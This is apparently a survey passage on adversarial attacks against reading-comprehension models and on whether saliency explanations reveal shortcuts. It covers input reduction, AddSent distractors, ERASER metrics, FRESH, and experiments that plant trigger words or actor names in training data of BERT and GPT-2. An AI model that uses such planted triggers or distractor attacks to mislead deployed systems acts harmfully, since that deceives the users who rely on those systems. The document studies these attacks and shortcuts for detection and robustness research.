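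Attacks on the passage are more prone to this problem. Kaushik and Lipton's results for another dataset, Who-did-What, show how much the number of candidates matters. Its questions ask for a missing person's name and offer 3.5 candidates on average. A model given only the passage answered 52.2% of them correctly, compared with 67.0% for a model given both the passage and the question. A passage cut to five words may offer even fewer candidates, so the model's default answer may often be the original one.

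The SQuAD baselines used full-length passages, so they do not measure how often a model would return the same span from five words without the original question. An attacker could measure this by giving the model the same five words with an empty question or a question about another passage. The original answer would have to survive more often than it does in these controls to show that the model was using the question.

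### Predictions that the training data did not determine

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the most detailed argument about out-of-distribution inputs in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Earlier critics had said that when a model does worse after words are removed, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues find this incomplete because, for a given trained model, removing the words did cause the change, and a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

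Hase and colleagues' own objection is about how people interpret saliency scores. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On out-of-distribution inputs, the model had no data to learn from, so its predictions depend more on the model prior (the preferences its designers built in through the architecture and training settings) and the random seed (which fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training examples). They call the resulting scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the scores convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

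They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and measures the change in the prediction. The training data contain no masks, so they don't determine what the model predicts for one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models trained with different seeds both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but give the mask 0.50 and 0.90. The score for "superb" is then 0.45 in one model and 0.05 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. Similarly, two reading-comprehension models could agree on every ordinary question and still differ on a five-word passage.

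The proposed remedy is to train on such inputs as well. In counterfactual training, each example appears twice in a batch, once intact and once with only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. Both copies have the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, and accuracy on one dataset rose very slightly.

All six tasks were text classification with two or three labels, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether a document supports a claim. None required the model to extract a span. If the method were applied to a reading-comprehension model, random deletion would often remove the answer, a problem that classifiers don't have. Copies without the answer would presumably have to be labelled "no answer" for training.

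The way of removing words also matters. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on two of the tasks, SNLI and the film-review dataset SST-2, with ten seeds each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways:

- telling the model's attention to ignore the words
- replacing them with the mask token
- cutting them out, so that the text becomes shorter
- setting their embeddings to zero
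- averaging the predictions over plausible replacements from a language model

Each comparison removed the same proportion of words, so a difference in accuracy suggests that some methods produce stranger inputs than others. The first two methods worked best. Cutting words out was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method for RoBERTa on SST-2, and zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse for BERT. Averaging over replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse, even though it fills the gaps with real words. Counterfactual training raised BERT's accuracy on damaged SNLI inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the methods it was tested with.

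Input reduction, sub-span and top-K attacks all delete words. Masking the same words instead could therefore change their success rates by several points, even on the same trained model.

### Random search as a baseline

Hase and colleagues also compared methods for choosing which words to keep. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. Random search tried random sets of words and kept the best. Their own method, Parallel Local Search, started with ten random sets and repeatedly tried swapping a kept word for a dropped one, accepting the swap if the result improved.

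The table shows how many percentage points of confidence BERT lost, averaged over explanations that kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. A negative number means BERT was more confident with the kept words alone than with the full text. The last column is for BERT after counterfactual training.

| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search | Random search, retrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
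| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 15.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 | −12.7 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | −10.2 | −6.0 |
| SST-2 | 2.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 2.7 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search at finding a few words that preserve a prediction. Random search tests many choices of words on the model and keeps the best, so LIME, the best of the saliency methods, could do worse than random search without ranking words worse than chance. LIME beat random search on several datasets at the opposite task, finding words whose removal lowers the model's confidence. But since random search can also find a few words that preserve a prediction, their existence is not evidence that saliency scores identified what the model relies on.

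The results in the last column partly support the undefined-behaviour view. On SNLI, random search found words that preserved all of the ordinary model's confidence, but the retrained model lost 15 points. SNLI predictions therefore seemed easy to preserve in large part because the ordinary model was unfamiliar with fragments. On BoolQ, Evidence Inference, FEVER and MultiRC, the retrained model was still more confident with the kept words alone than with the full input, so unfamiliarity cannot be the main reason for those results. These four tasks are the closest to the top-K attack, because each input pairs an intact question or claim with a document that lost words.

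But retraining also encouraged the model to stay confident. The damaged training examples kept their original labels, so the model learned to make its best guess from the remaining words. Feng and colleagues' entropy penalty instead trains a model to be unsure when given a fragment. Hase and colleagues point out that an ideal model trained their way would still lower its confidence when the missing words might have changed the label, but nothing guarantees that a real model will do this well.

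The claim about random seeds is the weakest part of the case when applied to input reduction. Hase and colleagues base it mainly on the known sensitivity of neural networks to their seeds, and their experiments measure accuracy and confidence, not how much the scores for one input vary between seeds. Feng and colleagues have some evidence against it. They used one model to find reduced SNLI inputs, then gave 50 from each of the three classes to a model with a different architecture. The second model made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with the roughly one third expected if the two models' predictions were unrelated. Longpre and colleagues similarly reported that reduced questions in question answering were largely unaffected by the training seed or the architecture. Something common to the models, most likely the training data, therefore determines much of their behaviour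 on these fragments, which fits a learned cue better than an accident.

### Whether a reader should abstain

An answer that stays the same after an attack may still be a fault, even if it reveals little about how the model reads ordinary text. People mistype questions and cut them short, and a search system may supply a passage that doesn't contain the answer. A deployed model should decline to answer in such cases. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 can abstain, so one test of this argument is to check whether they do so when attacked.

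Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0 and shortened the test questions without retraining the model. F1 was 75.6 on full questions, 36.4 on only the first half of each question, 22.8 on only the first word, and 49.5 with no question.

The rise at the end comes from abstention. According to *BERTVision* (2022), the development set has 5,928 answerable and 5,945 unanswerable questions, so always abstaining scores 50.1. BERT cannot tell the two kinds apart when the question is empty, so its score of 49.5 implies that it abstained about 99% of the time. With one-word questions, even if its whole score of 22.8 came from correct abstentions, it abstained on at most 46% of the unanswerable ones. BERT could therefore detect an empty question but often answered "Who" or "When".

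A human reader might also answer if the passage named only one person, so answering is not always unreasonable. Still, critics of the attacks attribute this behaviour to forced choice, and it occurred even with the option to abstain. An attacker who searched for the words that best preserve the answer would probably do better than the fixed rule used to shorten these questions.

Abstention can depend on a shortcut. When Sen and Saffari negated the questions, as in "Who wasn't the Norse leader", the reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 returned the original answer less than 3% of the time, while readers trained on four other datasets kept between 48% and 94% of their original scores. The SQuAD 2.0 reader could have learned to abstain whenever it saw "n't" or "never", rather than to understand negation, because 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable.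 Sen and Saffari also found that fewer models recognised an unanswerable question when it shared more words with the passage. Models may therefore be especially unlikely to abstain when a top-K passage keeps the words it shares with the question.

Abstaining is the wrong response to a distractor attack, because the passage still contains the right answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three models on SQuAD 1.1 or 2.0 and added an AddSent-style distractor sentence to passages with answerable questions. The table gives F1 before and after the attack. For the last column, the researchers prevented the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 from abstaining.

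| Model | Trained on 1.1 | Trained on 2.0 | Trained on 2.0, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions changed the models' errors, although at first it seems not to help. The attack made the 1.1 version of RoBERTa switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions. The 2.0 version did so on 8.0%, but it switched from a right answer to abstaining on another 20.5%. Tran and colleagues suggest that the 2.0 models detect the mismatch between the question and the distractor, then abstain instead of going back to the real answer. When they had to answer, the 2.0 models lost 15.5 to 18.9 points, compared with 21.0 to 24.6 for the 1.1 models.

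Forced choice therefore cannot be the main reason distractors work. Both the 1.1 readers and the 2.0 readers in the last column had to choose a span, and the 2.0 readers chose better. Their advantage came from training on questions that differ from the passage in small but important ways. That is hard to explain if the 1.1 readers' failures were only accidents on strange input. The distractors were also fluent sentences.

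### Teaching a reader that no span is good

The usual way of training readers to abstain may contribute to their poor judgement. Because Devlin and colleagues treat "no answer" as one more span, maximum likelihood rewards the reader for being certain of it too. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, changed this. For an unanswerable question with n tokens, their loss for the start position is

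−(1/n) Σₖ log pₖ

This loss is smallest when every token has the same probability, 1/n. Like Feng and colleagues' entropy penalty, it rewards equal probabilities, but it applies to complete questions. Equal probabilities are not enough to signal "no answer", because they depend only on the differences between scores, and the scores could all be high or all be low. A second loss therefore treats each token separately and pushes its score below zero unless it begins or ends a correct answer. The reader abstains if even the best span has a negative total score.

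They also gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, synthetic answer, so that the model could not learn that each question has only one. The next table compares this method with standard training on SQuAD 2.0. It shows the average percentage of unanswerable questions on which BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT abstained.

| Unanswerable questions | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|
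| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| SQuAD AGent, questions written without seeing the passage | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| ACE-whQA, nothing of the right type in the passage | 60.8 | 78.3 |
| ACE-whQA, something of the right type in the passage | 40.2 | 54.4 |

The models are overconfident on complete questions as well as on meaningless fragments. After standard training, they answered more than half of AGent's unanswerable questions, which were not designed to deceive. The gap between RoBERTa's scores on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and on AGent's grew during training. RoBERTa was apparently learning to spot the kind of unanswerable question that SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote, rather than to check in general whether the passage supports an answer.

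The new method lowered F1 on answerable SQuAD questions from 83.3 to 78.4, but it made the readers much more robust to added sentences. A distractor in the style of AddSent lowered F1 to 55.4 after standard training and 68.5 after the new training. A second attack added a sentence that repeated much of the question with a "not" in it, to make the reader abstain. It lowered F1 to 29.7 after standard training and 62.0 after the new training. Tran and Kretchmar credit the synthetic answers with most of the improvement against attacks, and the new loss with the better abstention on unfamiliar kinds of question. Neither change involved shortened questions or passages, so a reader trained this way might still answer a two-word question found by input reduction.

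## The view that a small sufficient text is a good explanation

Researchers who study explanations and people who run top-K attacks both look for a few words on which a model gives the same answer it gave for the full text. The researchers call these words a rationale and see the unchanged answer as a good sign, because it suggests they have found what the model needed.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

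DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two formulas for testing a rationale. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. The formulas compare the model's confidence before and after an edit:

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

Here x is the full input, r is the rationale, j is the model's original prediction and m(·)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to j. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the model stays confident with the rationale alone, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence without the rationale. If a passage states the winner of a race in two places, either sentence may get a very low sufficiency score, but removing only one will barely change the model's confidence. The low comprehensiveness score shows that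 the model had other evidence.

Both measures are still in use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes them among current tests of faithfulness (how well an explanation reflects what the model used) and notes that such tests give conflicting results.

To test a saliency method, DeYoung and colleagues took its top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as rationales and averaged the results. The table shows their scores for a BERT-based model on MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. The last column shows how well each ranking agrees with the evidence people marked, and higher scores are better.

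| Source of the scores | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.079 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| Gradient | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.224 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.244 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.029 | 0.186 |

Keeping only random words lowered the model's confidence by only about 8 points, so a low sufficiency score means little unless it is compared with the score for random words. LIME did best on both tests of the model, but its word choices matched people's the least among the three real methods. On two of the other datasets, its choices also matched people's best. Still, the words that best preserve a prediction need not be the ones a person would cite for it.

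### One score, two conclusions

Suppose that, for the invented question "Who took the cup at the 1950 regatta?", the model gives "Ortiz" a confidence of 0.92 on the full passage and 0.90 on five kept words. ERASER's sufficiency score is then 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, which makes the five words a nearly perfect explanation by that measure. Sachdeva and colleagues would count the same result as a successful attack and suspect a spurious correlation.

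Which of these conclusions to draw depends on the words the researcher kept. A careful person would accept the answer given "1950 regatta Ortiz took cup", but not given the sub-span attack's "Ortiz beat Novak and took". The model's confidence could be 0.90 in both cases, and the formula has no term for whether the words justify the answer.

That omission is deliberate. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), faithfulness concerns what the model does, not what a human would do with the same input. DeYoung and colleagues likewise distinguish faithful rationales from plausible ones, which people find agreeable. A rationale can therefore be a faithful explanation of a bad decision. If a reader picks "Ortiz" because it is the first name after the word "June", "June Ortiz" accurately explains the choice but is a bad reason for the answer. The words can defend the model only if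 they are faithful and also justify the answer.

The formulas were designed for classifiers, which causes a further problem in extractive question answering. Suppose the rationale is just "Ortiz". A reader that cannot abstain returns "Ortiz" with a confidence of 1, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 1 = −0.08. Removing "Ortiz" from the passage makes the original span impossible to select, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0 = 0.92. A rationale that merely repeats the answer therefore gets the best scores the formulas allow here.

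### Training a second model on the kept words

Jain and colleagues gave the explanation view its most direct test. Their system, FRESH, has three parts:

1. A support model learns the task from full texts and gives each word a saliency score, from either gradients or attention.
2. An extractor uses those scores to keep either the best contiguous stretch or the top-k words.
3. A separate classifier learns the task from the kept words alone and makes the final prediction.

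The scores from the first part need not be faithful. The final classifier receives only the rationale, so the discarded words cannot affect how it processes the rationale. Jain and colleagues therefore call the explanations faithful by construction. The sub-span and top-K attacks omit this classifier and give the fragment to the original model, which was trained only on full texts.

The next table gives F1 for BERT-based classifiers, using whichever of the two scoring methods worked better.

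| Task | Text kept | Full text | Contiguous | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Findings of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The classifier lost almost no performance on film reviews and MultiRC. Scattered words worked about as well as contiguous ones, so a model that keeps its answer when the text becomes ungrammatical is not, for that reason alone, faulty.

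Jain and colleagues also put people in the classifier's place. For 100 examples from each of two tasks, they showed people only the rationale and asked for the label. These are the percentages that people got right:

| Words shown | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence marked by people | 99 | 87 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92 | 69 |
| FRESH, top-k | 87 | 65 |
| Random contiguous stretch | 84 | 65 |
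| Random words | 65 | 58 |

The film-review results support the view that a small sufficient text is a good explanation well. People did 22 points better with FRESH's scattered words than with random ones, so those words did convey the reviewer's opinion. On MultiRC, which is much closer to reading comprehension, FRESH's stretches helped people hardly more than random stretches did, and the 4-point gap could be due to chance with only 100 examples. People were also no more confident with FRESH's stretches than with random ones.

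Jain and colleagues point out that people did about as well as the classifier, which is true on MultiRC mostly because the classifier was weak. The model got only 0.68 from the entire passage, whereas people reached 87% with good evidence. The model's rationales may preserve its performance so well because it made little use of the rest of the text.

It is also unclear how much "faithful by construction" guarantees, because the support model reads the whole text before the extractor chooses any words. If the support model decides that a mixed film review is positive, the extractor may keep only the praise, which the second classifier can easily label as positive. Hase and colleagues cite a similar objection by Jacovi and Goldberg, that people take such an explanation for the basis of a decision when it was chosen afterwards. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily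 show why the system selected a particular rationale or how the classifier uses it.

### How much of a passage a question needs

A short rationale is more believable if people also need only a short text to answer the question. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, counted the sentences a person would need to answer each of 50 questions from SQuAD and 50 from TriviaQA, whose documents are far longer.

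| Sentences needed | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 56% |
| Two | 6% | 28% |
| Three or more | 2% | 4% |
| Not answerable from the document | 2% | 12% |

The sample had only 50 questions, so the true share of SQuAD questions answerable from one sentence could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Even at the low end, if an attacker keeps the right sentence and removes the other four in a typical passage, a perfect reader should give the same answer on most questions.

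Reading-comprehension models also do well with one sentence. DCN+, a model from before BERT, had an F1 of 83.1 when Min and colleagues trained and tested it on full passages, and 85.1 when they used only the sentence containing the answer. Some of that gain came because someone who knew the answer had already narrowed the search. Min and colleagues therefore trained a selector to choose sentences without seeing the answer. A simpler model then scored 79.8 on the selected sentences, compared with 79.9 on full passages.

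However, these results do not extend to five-word fragments. SQuAD passages average 155 words in five sentences, so one sentence has about 31 words, enough to contain both the answer and the name, date or event that the question mentions.

One sentence can also be too little even when it contains the answer. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, the question is which theory says that slow geological processes are still at work. The first sentence of the passage says a book promoted uniformitarianism, and the second begins "This theory states" and describes the slow processes. A model given only the first sentence could answer "uniformitarianism" because it is the only doctrine mentioned. A person could make the same guess but could not confirm it without the second sentence or some knowledge of geology.

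Discarding text can also make a reader more robust. Min and colleagues gave two readers only the selector's top sentence from passages with an AddSent distractor. F1 rose from 52.6 to 59.7 for one reader and from 57.7 to 58.5 for the other. When the selector picks the right sentence, the distractor is left out of the reader's input. But both readers scored above 82 when given the correct sentence, so the selector must often have picked the wrong one.

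*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) describes similar results for models that first select part of the text as a rationale and then use it to make a prediction. On four of five tasks, these models generally withstood added sentences better than ordinary models did. On beer reviews, an attack lowered one rationale model's score from 95.4 to 89.7, and an ordinary model's from 93.8 to 59.5. On hotel reviews, the rationale models did worse. If the first step keeps the added sentence and drops the real evidence, the second step has little left to correct the mistake with.

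### The same search as explanation and as pathology

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a search that closely resembles input reduction. They repeatedly mask the feature whose masking lowers the model's confidence least until none remain, then restore features in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features form a "sufficient input subset". They then mask that subset and repeat the search until the remaining features no longer support the decision. For one beer review, this produced three separate groups of words, each enough on its own for the model to predict that the reviewer liked the aroma.

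Feng and colleagues considered the words left after input reduction pathological, but Carter and colleagues described what their own method left as sufficient justification "from the model's perspective". Their method also has a safeguard that the top-K attack lacks. It gives no explanation if the model reaches the same decision on an average, uninformative input, because no particular feature was responsible.

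Two years later, the same four researchers used the search in their study of masked CIFAR-10 photographs and called the results a failure. One network classified 95.2% of full images correctly and 94.8% of images reduced to 5% of their pixels. Four people classified 19.2% of such reduced images correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The network's confidence was on average 0.016 higher on the reduced images. This gives an ERASER sufficiency score of −0.016, which would count as excellent, but Carter and colleagues took the difference as a sign of "severe overinterpretation".

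They changed their verdict on the fragments but kept the method. They argue that if a model relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful explanation should show those patterns and so expose the shortcut, while a method that favors sensible-looking rationales could mislead its users.

### Comparing the model with a careful person

To interpret an answer that the model still gives after a passage is shortened, researchers need to show the same fragment to people. In a hypothetical test, the model answers correctly on 100 full passages. Researchers then cut each passage down to its most salient words, run the model again, and ask careful people whether the remaining words justify the original answer.

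| | People say the words justify the answer | People say they do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader keeps its answer** | 45: the words may be a sound, compact explanation | 15: the reader answers without adequate evidence |
| **Reader changes its answer or abstains** | 5: the reader fails where a person would not | 35: the reader responds to the loss of evidence |

The attack's success rate is 60%, but 45 of the 60 successes do not reveal a fault in the model. A better measure of the fault is how often the model kept its answer when the evidence was inadequate, which is 15 of 50 cases, or 30%.

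The model may have picked good evidence by luck in the 45 favourable cases, so they do not prove that it understood the text. A learned shortcut could explain the 15 unfavourable cases, but they could also have occurred because the model was forced to choose an answer or was given unfamiliar input. The human judgement does at least show that the words were not enough in those 15 cases.

Min and colleagues found failures like the five in the lower left. They examined 50 questions that DCN+ got wrong by exact match when it had only the answer sentence. Its answer was acceptable in 58% of them, but in 40% the sentence was enough for a person and DCN+ still failed.

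A test of whether a short text justifies an answer has to let people say that the text is not enough. In Jain and colleagues' study people had to choose a label, and in the tests of reduced questions they could guess correctly, so neither measured justification directly. A correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence was adequate either, because a claim can be true when the available evidence is insufficient to settle it, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out. For systems that retrieve documents, *Sufficient Context* (2024) labels the text as sufficient or insufficient and separately grades each response as correct, abstaining or wrong.

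Fact-checking research has directly compared what models and people treat as sufficient evidence. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed phrases and sentences from the evidence for a claim while keeping the text fluent, then asked people whether the missing information had been important. In 430 of 1,000 cases, all three models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient although people judged that it no longer was (*Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, 2022).

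Neither broken grammar nor forced choice can explain these errors, because the shortened evidence was still fluent and the models could have answered that there was not enough information. Atanasova and colleagues then trained models on evidence with information removed, which improved their ability to recognise insufficient evidence by up to 17.8 F1 points and their fact checking by up to 2.6.

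## Whether saliency scores find the cues a model uses

All three readings treat the few words that saliency scores pick out as words that matter to the model, but different saliency methods often pick different words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one film review and one BERT sentiment classifier. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the review, gradient times embedding and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score.

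To decide which method is right, a researcher has to know what the model uses. Planting a shortcut in the training data helps, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also points out, because the researcher then knows in advance what the model uses. Asking people to mark the important words doesn't help, because the model may rely on other words.

### Planting a shortcut

In its simplest form, the test by Bastings and colleagues has five steps:

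1. Invent two words that occur nowhere in the dataset, one for each label.
2. Copy some of the examples, insert one of the two words at a random place in each copy, and set the copy's label to match the word, whatever the text says.
3. Train one model on the original data plus the copies, and a second model of the same design on the original data alone.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain a planted word.
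5. Score the words of these texts with each saliency method and count how often the planted word comes first.

Step 4 checks that the model uses the shortcut. Models trained with the copies averaged more than 99.9% accuracy on these texts, while models trained without them got 50%, so only the planted words could have revealed the labels. The copies made each dataset 20% larger but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 points on average.

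The researchers also tested two harder shortcuts. In one, the label word determines the label only if a third invented word appears in the same text. In the other, both label words appear and the one that comes first determines the label. For both shortcuts, the researchers checked how many of the two relevant words were among the two with the highest scores.

The table gives the percentage of planted words that each method found in the film-review sentences of SST-2. "Gradient length" is the size of the gradient at a word, regardless of its direction. The LSTM is a recurrent network that predates BERT.

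| Model | Method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient length | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| LSTM | Gradient times embedding | 100 | 76 | 92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 72 | 83 |
| LSTM | LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 |
| BERT | Gradient length | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| BERT | Gradient times embedding | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29 | 58 | 31 |
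| BERT | LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 |

The sentences average 20 tokens, so a random guess would find a single planted word about 5% of the time. Every method did better than that, but the best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Using mask tokens instead of zeros as the baseline for integrated gradients raised its BERT figures to 71, 58 and 71, still far below those for gradient length.

These results are fairly reassuring about Feng and colleagues' experiments, which used gradient times embedding on a recurrent reader, but they count against using the same scores on BERT. They also affect how many words an attacker should keep. On a dataset of toxic comments, when words were ranked by the LSTM's gradient lengths, it took the top 26 on average to include both parts of the word-in-context shortcut, compared with two for BERT. A top-K attack that kept five words could easily lose half of the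 cue.

Each result comes from a single training run, and all the models were classifiers. Bastings and colleagues also tested only shortcuts made of particular words, because highlighted words show these more naturally than they show word overlap, the main suspected shortcut in reading comprehension. For example, if "cup" scores high in both the question and the passage, the scores alone do not show that the model compared the two.

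### When the researcher does not know the shortcut

Someone investigating an ordinary model doesn't know where to look for a spurious cue, unlike a researcher who has planted a word. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They made one class correlate with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

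To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to the class tied to that signal, and measured how many switched to that class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for any signal or class. They then compared saliency maps using a similarity measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

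In the table, the "ideal map" highlights the tag and nothing else.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays, gradient | Hand X-rays, integrated gradients | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Model that ignores the tag, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| The two models, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

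The methods highlighted the tag when a model used it, but also when a model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the model that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal map than those of the model that relied on it. A high score on a suspicious feature is therefore poor evidence by itself that the model uses that feature. No method reliably revealed a model's dependence on the blurred background.

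Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a shortcut when the investigator has only images without the signal. The last row of the table supports this only weakly, because the two models' maps were not very similar on their own scale. But an investigator usually has only one of the two models, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is missing from the image.

In a user study, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating of models that relied on a spurious signal was 4 without any explanation. With saliency maps from SmoothGrad it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about spurious signals. It fell to 2 only when people had both the warning and an explanation that tests whether a concept chosen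 in advance affects the model. Whether explanations can detect unknown spurious correlations remains disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may.

### Following a planted name through a classifier

Saliency scores are not the only way to find out what a model uses. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and traced their effect through GPT-2, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to classify sentiment. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The planted names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews. At test time, the researchers replaced the actor in each review and measured the accuracy:

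| Review | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The altered reviews were still normal text, with one actor's name swapped for another's, so unfamiliar input can't explain the errors. Even a rare shortcut can cause errors. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review whose actor's name was associated with the wrong label.

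To locate the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a neutral name. They copied the output of one component from one run into the other and measured how much the prediction changed. The planted name affected the prediction mainly through the first feed-forward layer and a few attention heads in the last layers. The feed-forward layer seems to look up features of the name, and the attention heads move information about the label to the position where the model makes its prediction.

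This route accounted for much of the shortcut, but not all of it. Replacing a neutral name with the one planted in negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. Keeping the neutral name and copying only the signals along this route lowered it by 11.0 points. Switching off the attention heads reduced the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than a point. This is stronger evidence than a high saliency score, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and the model's behaviour changed with it.

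They also turned these attention heads into a new saliency method and tested how well it distinguished planted names from neutral ones. It ranked them about as well as LIME and better than integrated gradients. It also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which helps when the right cut-off is unknown. It needs one run of the model, compared with the 3,000 used for LIME.

The new method may not work as well for reading comprehension, though. It gives a high score to the position where the model stores information about the label. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model might store the meaning of a whole sentence at the final full stop, which would then get the high score.

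### Predicting how a reader will behave

The most relevant test for extractive question answering comes from Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. They tested whether saliency scores computed only from an original question and passage can predict what the model will do when someone edits the text. The edited versions are fluent and realistic.

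One example is a yes-or-no question about two films that the passage calls documentaries. The model correctly answered "yes", and integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary". The model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced either or both occurrences with "romance", although someone looking at the scores would probably think it had compared the two words.

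#### Scores for words and scores for pairs

Ye and colleagues suspected that scores for single words are a poor fit for reading comprehension, where the model has to relate the question to the passage. They therefore compared methods that score single words with methods that score pairs of tokens.

One of these, attention attribution, starts from the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on each of the others. It applies the idea of integrated gradients to the weights instead of the embeddings:

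sᵢⱼ = Σ Aᵢⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA) / ∂Aᵢⱼ dα

Here A is the set of attention weights, F is the model's output, and the sum runs over all layers and heads. As α goes from 0 to 1, every attention weight grows from zero to its real value. Weights in later layers normally depend on the earlier layers, so setting all the weights at once can distort the gradients. Ye and colleagues' own version changes the weights one layer at a time and lets the model compute the rest as usual.

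To turn the scores into a prediction, they add up those that involve a chosen set of words P:

f = Σ sᵢ for i in P (word scores)

f = Σ sᵢⱼ for i in P or j in P (pair scores)

They then predict one outcome if f is above a threshold and the other if it is below.

#### Three kinds of edits

The first experiment used 50 yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA that compare a property of two things, such as the nationality of two astronauts. P contained the words for that property in the passage. Swapping these words gave four versions of each passage. A high f predicted that the reader would change its answer for at least one version.

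The next 50 questions, also from HotpotQA, required two steps. One asks which government position a woman held and identifies her through another fact. The strongest pair scores linked "what government position" to "United States Ambassador", which suggested that the reader was ignoring the part that identified her. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton had been secretary of state, the reader changed its answer to that position. For these questions, f was the main part's share of the question's total importance, and a high share predicted that such a sentence would mislead the reader.

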